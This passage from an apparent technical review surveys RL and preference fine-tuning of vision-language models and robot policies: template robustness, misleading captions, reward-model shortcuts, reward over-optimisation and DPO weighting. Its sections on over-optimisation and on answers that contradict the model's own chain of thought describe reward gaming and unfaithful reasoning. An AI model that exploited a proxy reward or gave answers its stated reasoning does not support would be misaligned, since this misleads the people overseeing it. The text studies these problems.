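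| Training method | Training template (%) | Changed templates (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one template | 44.2 | 41.9 | −2.3 |
| Three-level reward and adversary, one template | 44.3 | 43.4 | −0.9 |
| Three-level reward, five templates | 44.4 | 44.4 | 0.0 |
| Full PIRL | 44.5 | 45.1 | +0.6 |

Tang and colleagues treat differences of up to about 1.5 points as inconclusive, and removing the adversary changed the result by only 0.6 points. The ablation omits training on five templates alone, but results elsewhere in the paper show that this baseline lost an average of 0.6 points on the same three tests. Full PIRL is only 1.2 points better. Tang and colleagues accept that the ablation does not isolate what the reward or the adversary adds to training on several templates. Training on several templates requires no new algorithm, so it is a sensible first step for anyone who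 wants a model to tolerate new ones.

A harsher test suggests that all of these methods produce only limited generalisation. It changes the image, the question type and the wording, for example by cropping the picture or adding irrelevant sentences. On VQA-RAD, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 64.7% to 66.1%, while GRPO with one template fell from 73.5% to 61.4% and PIRL fell from 72.6% to 65.3%. Every fine-tuned version of this model ended up below the original. Some of the changes may alter the correct answer, so the test does not measure robustness alone. But the original model faced the same changes without losing accuracy, so harder questions are unlikely to fully explain the drops. PIRL did better with Qwen3-VL-8B, scoring 71.2% against 69.0% for the original.

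### Misleading captions and reasoning

Changing a template doesn't change the information in the prompt. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, a study from Apple, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) added false information instead. They tested five publicly available models, which other teams had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using RL, on simple questions about counting and the positions of objects.

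In one condition, the researchers put a false caption before the question. For example, "How many chairs are in the image?" might follow the caption "This is an image with five chairs" when there were three. In another, they wrote the beginning of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering, so that it favoured a wrong answer, and let the model continue from there. The image and question stayed the same, so a model that used the image could still answer correctly.

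Both kinds of false text substantially reduced accuracy, although some models held up much better than others. Adding "But I might be wrong" after the caption recovered part of the loss. An uninformative caption, "This is an image", made little difference, while true captions raised accuracy considerably. The models were therefore responding to what the captions claimed, not just to the presence of extra words. Giving the models an "I'm not sure" option tended to reduce accuracy further.

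A related test shows the size of the effect more clearly. The models had to draw a box around an object described by a phrase, while a caption pointed to the wrong side of the image. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the predicted box overlapped the correct one. The false caption reduced the average overlap by 6% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Among the RL-tuned models, the reduction was 6% for VLAA-Thinker, 13% for Vision-R1, 39% for SpaceR and 52% for Video-R1. A false opening to the reasoning reduced SpaceR's overlap by 80%.

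Not all of this can be attributed to RL. VLAA-Thinker was no more vulnerable to the caption than the model it came from. InternVL3-8B, a base model from a different family, lost 20%, while a version fine-tuned for spatial reasoning lost only 2%. The five RL-tuned models also differ in data and training methods, and several went through SFT first.

### The comparison with closed models

Zhao and colleagues gave the same question-answering tests to four closed models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026). These lost less accuracy than the open models, and their answers matched their stated reasoning more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. The researchers conclude that the weakness comes from current open-source RL fine-tuning and is not inherent in the task.

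The results show that a model can resist much of this misleading text. They are weaker evidence about the role of RL, because the closed models may also differ in size, pre-training data and much else. The closed models were also tested slightly differently. The researchers could not write the start of a closed model's reasoning, so they put the false reasoning in the prompt and insisted that the model continue from it. They also left out cases where a closed model refused or returned nothing.

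Some of the closed models' errors are open to interpretation. Gemini 2.5 Pro received a picture of four bananas with the caption "This is an image with zero bananas" and was asked how many there were. It counted four and noted the contradiction, but treated the caption as the premise of a puzzle and answered zero. The answer is wrong about the picture, even though the model had counted the bananas correctly.

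### Answers that contradict the reasoning

The reward in these systems usually depends on the final answer and, to a small extent, on the format, but not on whether the chain of thought supports the answer. Two policies that give the same answers with different reasoning therefore earn the same reward. This is the same kind of tie as before, except that the policies already differ on the training prompts, so the difference is visible without a change of distribution.

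Zhao and colleagues checked whether the conclusion of each model's reasoning matched its final answer. They call this faithfulness, but "consistency" is a better word, since reasoning can match an answer without having produced it. In one example, they started SpaceR's reasoning with the false claim that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture. The model continued from that claim and concluded that the apples were at the top, but then gave the correct answer, "bottom right".

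Many of the correct answers that models gave after a false start were inconsistent with their reasoning, and the models that kept the highest accuracy tended to be the least consistent. High accuracy under misleading reasoning can therefore mean that a model's answer has little to do with the reasoning it shows.

A language model, Qwen3-32B, made these judgements. To check them, three people independently labelled each of 600 responses, and the model's labels matched the majority label in 91.8% of cases. In most of the mismatches, the model labelled a response inconsistent and people labelled it consistent, so the study may slightly overstate how often models contradict themselves.

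To see how these problems develop, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves using GRPO. The reward was 0 for a badly formatted response, 0.1 for a correctly formatted wrong answer and 1 for a correctly formatted right answer. Much like PIRL's reward, this distinguishes wrong answers from formatting failures, but it did not make the model resistant to false captions.

Including such text in training did help. In the augmented runs, each counting or spatial question had a 10% chance of appearing with each of four additions: a true caption, a false caption, a true start to the reasoning, or a false start. The other 60% of the time it appeared unchanged. The mixture matters because a model trained only with false captions could learn to reject every caption without using the picture. After this training, accuracy with false captions was close to accuracy without them. The improvement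 was smaller for false reasoning, perhaps because a model tends to continue a line of reasoning once it has started.

But as training progressed, accuracy rose while the answers generally became less consistent with the reasoning, even on ordinary prompts and in the augmented runs. The augmentation had changed the training prompts, but the reward still did not depend on the reasoning. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, sometimes more than between runs with different training data. Small differences between the training mixtures therefore deserve little weight.

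The researchers then rewarded consistency directly, giving credit for a correct answer only if Qwen3 judged that the reasoning supported it. This kept reasoning and answers aligned, but when they combined it with the augmented data, training became unstable and tended to collapse into following the true captions and true reasoning without learning to tell them from false ones.

Unlike in the earlier failures, the reward here favours a model that checks the picture, because a model that believes every caption loses reward whenever the caption is false. But checking is hard to learn. When a true caption is present, believing it is an easy way to produce a right answer with matching reasoning. When the reasoning starts with a false claim, the model now has to correct itself openly, because silently giving the right answer no longer earns credit. If it almost never does so, GRPO has almost no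 successful attempts to reinforce. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the method would need a base model that can already distinguish valid from invalid text.

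## How preference data teaches shortcuts

A fixed rule can check a numerical answer but not whether a description of a photograph is accurate and helpful. For tasks like describing photographs, developers use preference data, in which a person or a stronger model has marked the better of two responses. They either train a reward model on these pairs or train the policy on them directly with DPO.

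Three faults are easy to confuse because each can produce a model that scores well but answers badly. The reward model can learn the wrong cue. The policy can drift towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. DPO can overfit pairs with an obvious winner. These faults have different causes, so a remedy for one may do little for another.

### Reward models that barely need the image

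A multimodal reward model reads an image, a question and a response, and outputs one number. Write $x$ for the image and question together, $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The standard loss for a pair is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that $y^+$ wins. Any cue that separates preferred from rejected responses lowers this loss. If the rejected responses have a recognisable style, the model can learn the style without comparing the response with the picture.

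Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, call such cues "unimodal" spurious correlations because they involve only the text. They built three reward models from InternVL2-8B, a VLM with about 8 billion parameters, and trained each on a different preference dataset. In VLFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4V rated the responses. In POVID, each rejected response is a standard answer with invented details inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's responses.

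The researchers then removed the images in two ways. In the text-only test, a reward model trained with images ranks the responses without them. In text-only training, the model is both trained and tested without images. The table shows how often each version ranked the preferred response higher on new pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

| Accuracy (%) | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
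| Images in training and test | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Images in training only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Removing the images from the test lowered the normally trained models' scores by only 2.8 points on average, so the text alone was nearly enough to pick the winner. The models may still use the images when they have them.

When Li and colleagues tested each normally trained model on the other two datasets, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID ranked every POVID test pair correctly but only 47.8% of RLHF-V pairs, slightly worse than guessing. Text-only models also transferred badly, so the cues they had learned were specific to each dataset.

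Li and colleagues also split each of these unfamiliar test sets by whether a text-only model ranked the pair correctly. The normal model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Part of this gap probably reflects difficulty, since pairs that are hard for one model are often hard for a similar one. But the gap is very large for a model that is supposed to use the image.

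Response length is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. The preferred response is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a model that learned from RLHF-V to prefer long answers would usually be wrong on POVID. Yet text-only accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers balanced the test sets for length. In POVID, the inserted details are often irrelevant to the question, so a model can learn to penalise irrelevant description without assessing whether it is true.

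### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

The remedy of Li and colleagues uses the text-only model as a detector. They train it alongside the normal reward model and multiply the normal model's loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{RM}} + L_{\text{text}}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the text-only model's loss on the same pair. Suppose the normal model gives the preferred response an 80% chance of winning, a loss of 0.22. If the text-only model gives it 95%, its loss is 0.05 and the weight is about 0.19. If the text-only model gives it 20%, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is about 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the wording points the wrong way. After training, the developers discard the text-only model.

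Reweighting raised average accuracy across datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the models' own datasets fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. That is a good trade-off for anyone who will use the reward model on new data. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut, but it assumes that the shortcut is in the text, so a model that scored responses by the picture's background would need a different detector.

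The reward models were also used to choose among 64 answers that InternVL2-8B generated to each question. On MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 with no selection. Picking the answers that the standard RLHF-V reward model rated highest lowered the score to 39.9, whereas using the reweighted version raised it to 44.5.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model can also fail after learning a cue that was perfectly reliable in its training data. Suppose a developer tunes an image generator on a learned score. In the reward model's training pairs, colour saturation runs from 1 to 3 on some scale, and people always prefer the more vivid picture. The reward model learns to give three points per unit of saturation. People's actual liking follows $6s - s^2$, where $s$ is the saturation:

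| Saturation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| True quality | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

The reward model ranks every training pair correctly and would do the same for similar held-out pairs. But the developer cannot tell from its score that tuning should stop at saturation level 3. At level 5, the score has risen fivefold, but people like the garish pictures no more than the dull ones at level 1. An ordinary test set misses this problem because the tuning itself produces the pictures on which the reward model fails.

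*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured reward over-optimisation in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. The researchers used it to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

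For best-of-$n$ selection, in which the proxy picks the best of $n$ responses, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$. A policy that moves twice as far as that loses the whole gain.

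Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to out-of-distribution failures of the reward model, as in the example of the vivid pictures, because random error in the proxy cannot explain it. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, with both normally distributed. Responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy are then, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. True quality rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it still rises.

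### What DPO does with an obvious pair

DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss has the same form. For one pair it is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right].$$

The margin $m$ measures how much more the model has raised the probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, compared with the reference model. In effect, each response's reward is $\beta$ times its log ratio.

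Suppose the preferred response to a photograph of a dog on a sofa is "A dog is asleep on the sofa" and the rejected one is "An elephant is asleep on the sofa". The model already assigns a much higher probability to the preferred response before DPO begins. But the margin measures only changes from the reference model, so it starts at 0 and the loss starts at 0.69, the same as for a pair the model can't distinguish.

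The loss pushes the margin up with strength $1 - \sigma(m)$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when $m = 2$ and 0.02 when $m = 4$, and never reaches zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, reaching $m = 2$ means multiplying the odds of the dog sentence over the elephant sentence by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, to teach a distinction the model could already make. A pair that differs only in whether there are two or three cushions is more useful, but its margin grows more slowly because the model has to use fine detail in the picture.

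Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied this imbalance in *DA-DPO* using 180,000 preference pairs. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open VLM, on 90% of the pairs and held out the rest. They sorted the held-out pairs into four equal groups by estimated difficulty and tracked their rewards during training. Rewards for the harder groups stayed below those for the easier groups.

Qiu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to easy pairs. The reward curves alone are weak evidence for that, since a model that had learned the task well would also separate a dog from an elephant more confidently than two cushions from three. Training a separate model on each quarter of the data, split by difficulty, tested the idea more directly but gave mixed results. When CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, estimated the difficulty, the model trained on the hardest quarter hallucinated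 objects in 41.3% of its descriptions on one benchmark, and the model trained on the easiest quarter did so in 52.7%. When a VLM estimated the difficulty instead, the figures were 46.7% and 46.3%.

### Difficulty weighting in DA-DPO

DA-DPO stands for difficulty-aware DPO. It estimates how obvious each pair is before training, in three steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each response matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B computes the log-probability of each response.
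2. For each of the two models, the preferred response's value minus the rejected one's gives a gap. The method converts the gaps to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means an obvious winner.
3. It averages the two results, giving more weight to the model that identifies the preferred response more often, and adds 1.

The result is a factor $c$ between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest, and the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(c\,m)$. Its gradient with respect to the margin $m$ has magnitude $c\,(1-\sigma(c\,m))$. At the start of training, when $m = 0$, this is 1.0 for the easiest pair and 0.5 for the hardest. The two are equal at a margin of about 0.9, and by $m = 2$ they are 0.04 for the easiest and 0.12 for the hardest. DA-DPO thus weights easy pairs more than hard ones at small margins and less at large margins, so Qiu and colleagues are only partly right to describe it as giving easy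 pairs less weight. Unlike a curriculum, it doesn't change the order of the training data.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. AMBER's hallucination rate is the share of image descriptions that contain something not in the picture, so lower is better. GQA and SEED-Bench measure accuracy on questions about images.

| | AMBER hallucination rate (%) | GQA (%) | SEED-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
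| Before preference training | 36.4 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 35.7 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 30.0 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 29.4 | 56.8 | 54.7 |
| DA-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 28.0 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

In *DA-DPO*, difficulty weighting reduces hallucinations by about 2 percentage points. The paper's headline comparison shows a larger fall, from 35.7% to 28.0%, but it compares plain DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ with DA-DPO at $\beta = 0.2$, and plain DPO reaches 30.0% at $\beta = 0.2$. The weighting's advantage on SEED-Bench is much larger and is better evidence for the method. Preference training still left the model slightly worse than before on both question-answering tests.

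DPO can also learn the wrong cue. Its loss does not require the margin to depend on the image, so the elephant sentence might lose only because it is an unusual sentence. *mDPO* (2024) had already identified this tendency to ignore the image. Its remedy adds comparisons that keep the question and response the same and change only the image, with one image fitting the response better than the other. The text is identical on both sides, so only the image can determine the winner.

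### How far the usual remedies go

The KL penalty mainly addresses over-optimisation, by keeping the policy close to responses that the reward model can score reliably. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, however, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

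A KL limit is weaker protection against a reward model that has learned the wrong cue. The usual formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, gives a KL divergence of only about 3.2 for choosing the best of 64 answers, yet selecting with the RLHF-V reward model at that level made answers worse. In DPO, raising $\beta$ restrains the change on every pair, including subtle ones. DA-DPO's factor is meant to apply that restraint selectively.

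Ensembles combine several models and give less weight to responses on which the models disagree. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several DPO models on separate parts of the data. Apart from a correction term, they give each response the lowest probability any model assigns it, then rescale. If three models give a response 30%, 25% and 1%, it gets 1% before rescaling. The researchers report improvements over DPO on text models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

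Training several reward models on separate parts of the data is a reasonable defence against over-optimisation, since models trained on different pairs are likely to make different mistakes on unfamiliar responses. It is much less promising when a shortcut is present throughout the dataset. Ten reward models trained on separate parts of POVID could all learn to penalise irrelevant description, and their agreement would be misleading. Splitting the data at random also gives each model the same mixture of easy and hard pairs.

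More preference data helps with over-optimisation, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxy reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of text responses, again with a larger reward model in place of people. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In the most favourable case of their theory, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 37%. The theory pessimistically assumes that the quality of one response reveals nothing about the quality of another, but the experiments fitted the predicted curve well.

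The variety of preference data seems to affect shortcut learning more than the amount does. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 training instructions to 3,000, average accuracy on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%. The model trained on 16,000 POVID instructions averaged only 53.9% on the datasets it had not seen.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used a varied set of 317,000 preference pairs covering text, image understanding, and image and video generation. Some pairs include a written criterion, so the preferred response can change with the criterion. On the paper's own benchmark, its reward model chose the response that people preferred in 73.7% of cases, excluding ties. The benchmark and the training data share some sources, including VLFeedback, so this score does not cleanly measure performance on unfamiliar data. Pooling datasets also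 does not guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts, because it may be able to learn a separate one for each source.

A new source of preference pairs does not necessarily fix the imbalance between easy and hard pairs. Qiu and colleagues repeated their comparison on 10,000 pairs labelled by people, and DA-DPO still had a lower hallucination rate than plain DPO, 27.6% against 33.7%. Deleting easy pairs from the original dataset was not a good substitute for DA-DPO's weighting. Removing the easiest half raised plain DPO's GQA accuracy from 45.3% to 56.3% but lowered its SEED-Bench accuracy from 57.7% to 52.2%.

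## Whether reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation

RL can leave a model dependent on its training template or on a faulty reward model. Many researchers nevertheless believe that it handles new conditions better than imitation does. The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became the slogan for this belief. The title makes two claims, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

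### When the rules change

Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open VLM, on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model sees four cards and has to write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. The prompt included the rule for face cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, so the same hand could need a different equation. For example, a queen, a two and two aces give (10 + 2) × (1 + 1) under the training rule and 12 × 2 × 1 × 1 under the test rule.

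In the other task, V-IRL, the model navigates streets using written directions and photographs. It gave compass directions such as "northeast" in training and had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. Both tasks also had a version in which text replaced the images.

The researchers first trained the model with SFT to stabilise its answer format, then continued with either PPO or more SFT. The table shows accuracy under the changed rules. For navigation, accuracy is the share of individual steps that were correct.

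| Accuracy under the changed rule (%) | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL improved accuracy every time, but by only 3 to 3.5 points in the card game. Most of the difference between RL and SFT arises because further SFT lowered accuracy. After further SFT, the navigation model was right only 1.3% of the time. Guessing among a handful of turns should do better than that, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions.

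Chu and colleagues also changed the images, training on black suits and testing on red ones, or training in New York and testing in other cities. They report that RL generalised here too, while SFT struggled. Their RL setup let the model revise an answer after feedback from a checker, and allowing more revisions improved generalisation. Part of RL's advantage may therefore come from practice at revising answers, which ordinary imitation does not provide.

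### The same comparison on a robot

Liu and colleagues also ran their simulated carrot-and-plate tests on a version of OpenVLA trained with RL on the same tables, objects and positions as the SFT model. The SFT demonstrations came from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. The researchers tried up to 64,000 demonstrations, but success levelled off at about 16,000, so they used the model trained on that number as the baseline. For RL they used PPO, which did better than GRPO and DPO on this task. The robot earned a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it.

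On unseen objects and tables, RL did 42.6% better than the SFT baseline. This must be a relative figure, since the gap was 26 percentage points on unseen objects and 12.5 on unseen tables in separate tests. RL had a large advantage in execution, a moderate one in semantics and none in vision.

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) repeated the experiment in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*. The table averages the results of the tests in each category.

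| Success (%) | SFT, original | RL, original | SFT, repeat | RL, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 | 82 | 92 |
| Vision | 64.2 | 76.6 | 74 | 76 |
| Semantics | 54.0 | 72.8 | 60 | 75 |
| Execution | 39.8 | 78.3 | 46 | 82 |

Liu and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable under training conditions, but their figures for the two differ by almost 16 points. The finding that RL has no advantage in vision holds only for the relative drop in performance, which was roughly 18% for both methods. RL succeeded more often on all five visual tests.

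In their repeat of the experiment, Poyarkov and colleagues used only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped SFT early, yet their SFT model beat the original one in every category. Against this baseline, RL's visual advantage shrank from 12 points to 2, while its execution advantage hardly changed, at 36 points. A weak SFT baseline therefore seems to explain much of the original visual gap, but not the execution gap.

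Both experiments tested one model on one pick-and-place task in one simulator. They don't show whether the result holds on physical robots, which work combining RL with domain randomisation addresses more directly. Another limitation is that the SFT model learned from a planner's demonstrations. People vary their movements more than a planner does, so human demonstrations might have given the model more to learn from.

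At least four differences between RL and SFT could explain these results. RL visits situations that demonstrations leave out, GRPO ignores the hardest training prompts, SFT experiments often use prompts that vary little, and RL may change the pre-trained model less.

### Situations that demonstrations leave out

A planner that always grasps the carrot cleanly produces no demonstrations of what to do after a failed grasp. Suppose an imitating robot has a 1% chance at each step of straying from the demonstrated path and cannot find its way back. Over this benchmark's 80-step episodes, its chance of staying on the path throughout would be $0.99^{80} \approx 0.45$, so it would stray in about 55% of episodes. Liu and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that the performance lost to such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. A longer task gives the robot more chances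 to stray and more steps to spend off the path once it has.

Under RL, the robot trains on the consequences of its own actions, including its mistakes. Liu and colleagues found that the RL robot's training episodes covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles than the SFT robot's. When given an unfamiliar object, the SFT robot kept trying to grasp it even though it was already holding it, while the RL robot lifted the object and finished the task. The RL robot also recovered from failed grasps and adjusted when objects moved partway through the task.

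Greater overall competence cannot explain RL's advantage over SFT in the execution tests, because the advantage appeared while the RL model was still worse at the ordinary task. After 1 million steps of PPO, the half-trained model from Poyarkov and colleagues scored 67% in the execution tests, against 46% for the SFT model. It still scored lower than the SFT model under training conditions (75% against 82%) and in the visual tests (65% against 74%).

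However, RL does not always bring this benefit. When Poyarkov and colleagues started PPO from their SFT model, the model reached 87% under training conditions after 1 million steps but only 51% in the execution tests. They suggest that a model becomes harder to adapt once it has fitted the demonstrations closely. A robot that already succeeds most of the time may also make too few mistakes to get much practice at recovering from them. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

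Demonstrations worked much better as a temporary guide. In another version, the researchers didn't start the RL model from the SFT weights, but added a KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model. They kept the penalty constant for 100,000 steps, then reduced it to zero over the next 200,000. After 1 million steps, the model succeeded in 93% of episodes under training conditions and 79% in the execution tests, close to what plain PPO achieved with twice as much training.

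Each of these comparisons rests on only one or two training runs, so small differences mean little. With a much weaker penalty, average OOD success was 52%, compared with 64% for plain PPO after the same number of steps. It is unclear why a weak penalty would do worse than none.

### The prompts that GRPO ignores

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all its attempts earn the same reward. Suppose the model has probability $p$ of answering a prompt correctly and makes $G$ independent attempts. They all succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed outcome, and so of any learning signal, is therefore

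$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With eight attempts, this is about 0.99 for $p = 0.5$, 0.34 for $p = 0.05$ and 0.08 for $p = 0.01$. GRPO therefore skips the hardest prompts more than 90% of the time, and the easiest just as often. SFT trains on every example, and its loss is largest where the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

These numbers slightly overstate how strict GRPO's filter is. A lone success in a group gets a large advantage, so a hard prompt has a strong effect on the rare occasions when an attempt succeeds. The set of prompts filtered out also changes during training, because a prompt the model can't solve at first can become solvable, though still difficult, as the model improves.

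Lu and colleagues propose that this filtering explains why RL generalises better than SFT in VLMs. They had the model answer each training example eight times, and called the example easy if every answer was right, hard if every answer was wrong and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT on equal-sized sets of each kind. The hard examples produced the trade-off described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 7.08 points on ImageNet but lost 14.07 on ImageNet-R. Medium examples raised ImageNet accuracy by 7.26 points and ImageNet-R accuracy by 1.35, so the model could improve on ImageNet without the hard examples.

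One reason may be the scoring. An answer counted only if it matched the label exactly, so some "hard" photographs may have ambiguous labels to which the model gave a reasonable alternative. SFT then pushes the model strongly towards the official label. Lu and colleagues also suspect ambiguous or noisy examples, and found that hard examples caused much larger updates than others. When hard examples made up only 5% of the training data, accuracy was 3.74 points lower on ImageNet-R and 2.51 points lower on ImageNet-A than with none.

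Their remedy, difficulty-curated SFT (DC-SFT), removes the hard examples before training. One version keeps only medium examples, as GRPO's filter roughly does, and the other keeps easy and medium ones. The table compares both versions with ordinary SFT and GRPO on the full dataset. RefCOCO, Ref-L4 and Lisa test visual grounding, in which the model draws a box around the object a phrase describes. ImageNet and RefCOCO are the in-distribution tests, and the last column gives the average score on the other four.

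| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | RefCOCO | Ref-L4 | Lisa | OOD mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before this training | 76.6 | 60.5 | 31.9 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 57.7 |
| 3B, SFT | 91.9 | 54.2 | 34.6 | 90.5 | 73.3 | 63.9 | 56.5 |
| 3B, GRPO | 89.3 | 57.7 | 35.2 | 90.6 | 74.5 | 65.9 | 58.3 |
| 3B, SFT on medium | 90.2 | 60.1 | 37.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| 3B, SFT on easy and medium | 89.4 | 61.7 | 37.3 | 90.3 | 73.9 | 64.9 | 59.4 |
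| 7B, before this training | 78.3 | 57.3 | 41.1 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 59.1 |
| 7B, SFT | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 90.0 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 57.6 |
| 7B, GRPO | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 89.9 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 59.5 |
| 7B, SFT on medium | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 90.2 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 60.4 |
| 7B, SFT on easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 61.1 |

Lu and colleagues report an average of 62.10 for the last row, but the four scores average 61.10, so the lead over GRPO is about 1.6 points, not the 2.62 they report. GRPO's average is within a point of the score before training for both model sizes. As in the card game, RL looks good out of distribution partly because ordinary SFT made the model worse.

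DC-SFT's advantage also varies by task. It is clearest in image classification, while GRPO has the best score in three of the four OOD grounding comparisons. However, even including the time needed to sort the examples, DC-SFT was 4.9 times as efficient as GRPO on ImageNet and 3.2 times as efficient on RefCOCO.

These results show that filtering is enough for SFT to match GRPO on these tasks. They are weaker evidence that filtering is why GRPO generalises well. GRPO also ignores easy examples, yet putting them back improved SFT's average. The filter also cannot explain the robot results, because those came from PPO, which has no such filter.

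### Prompts that never vary

In the rule-change experiments, every SFT example stated the same rule, and a model can fit such data without using the statement of the rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with text-only models on GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

In Sokoban training, the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the test prompts renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones. In a second, "fake" test, the prompt specified numbers but the checker accepted only the original words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but ignored the instruction about how to state its moves.

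They made two changes to the training data. First, they varied the instructions, giving the commands random names in each Sokoban example and the face cards several values in the card game. Second, they replaced bare answers with demonstrations that included a chain of reasoning. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Success (%) | Sokoban, training commands | Sokoban, numbered commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, J = Q = K = 10 (training) | Cards, J = Q = K = 5 | Cards, J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 |
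|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT, answers only, varied instructions | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, reasoning, varied instructions | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| RL | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varied instructions almost completely solved the problem of renamed commands. Lin and colleagues go too far when they say that varied instructions also resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. With the card values from the original test (11, 12 and 13), varied instructions alone left the success rate at 7%. The training data contained no card values above 10, so this test required new arithmetic as well as attention to the rule. Training on reasoning demonstrations raised success to 86%, even when the training instructions never varied.

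The RL model here produced reasoning before its answer, so comparing it with SFT on bare answers changes both the training method and the output format. Once SFT also included reasoning, most of RL's advantage in this table disappeared or reversed. Models trained with RL can also overfit to fixed prompts, as did the VLMs that lost accuracy under new templates.

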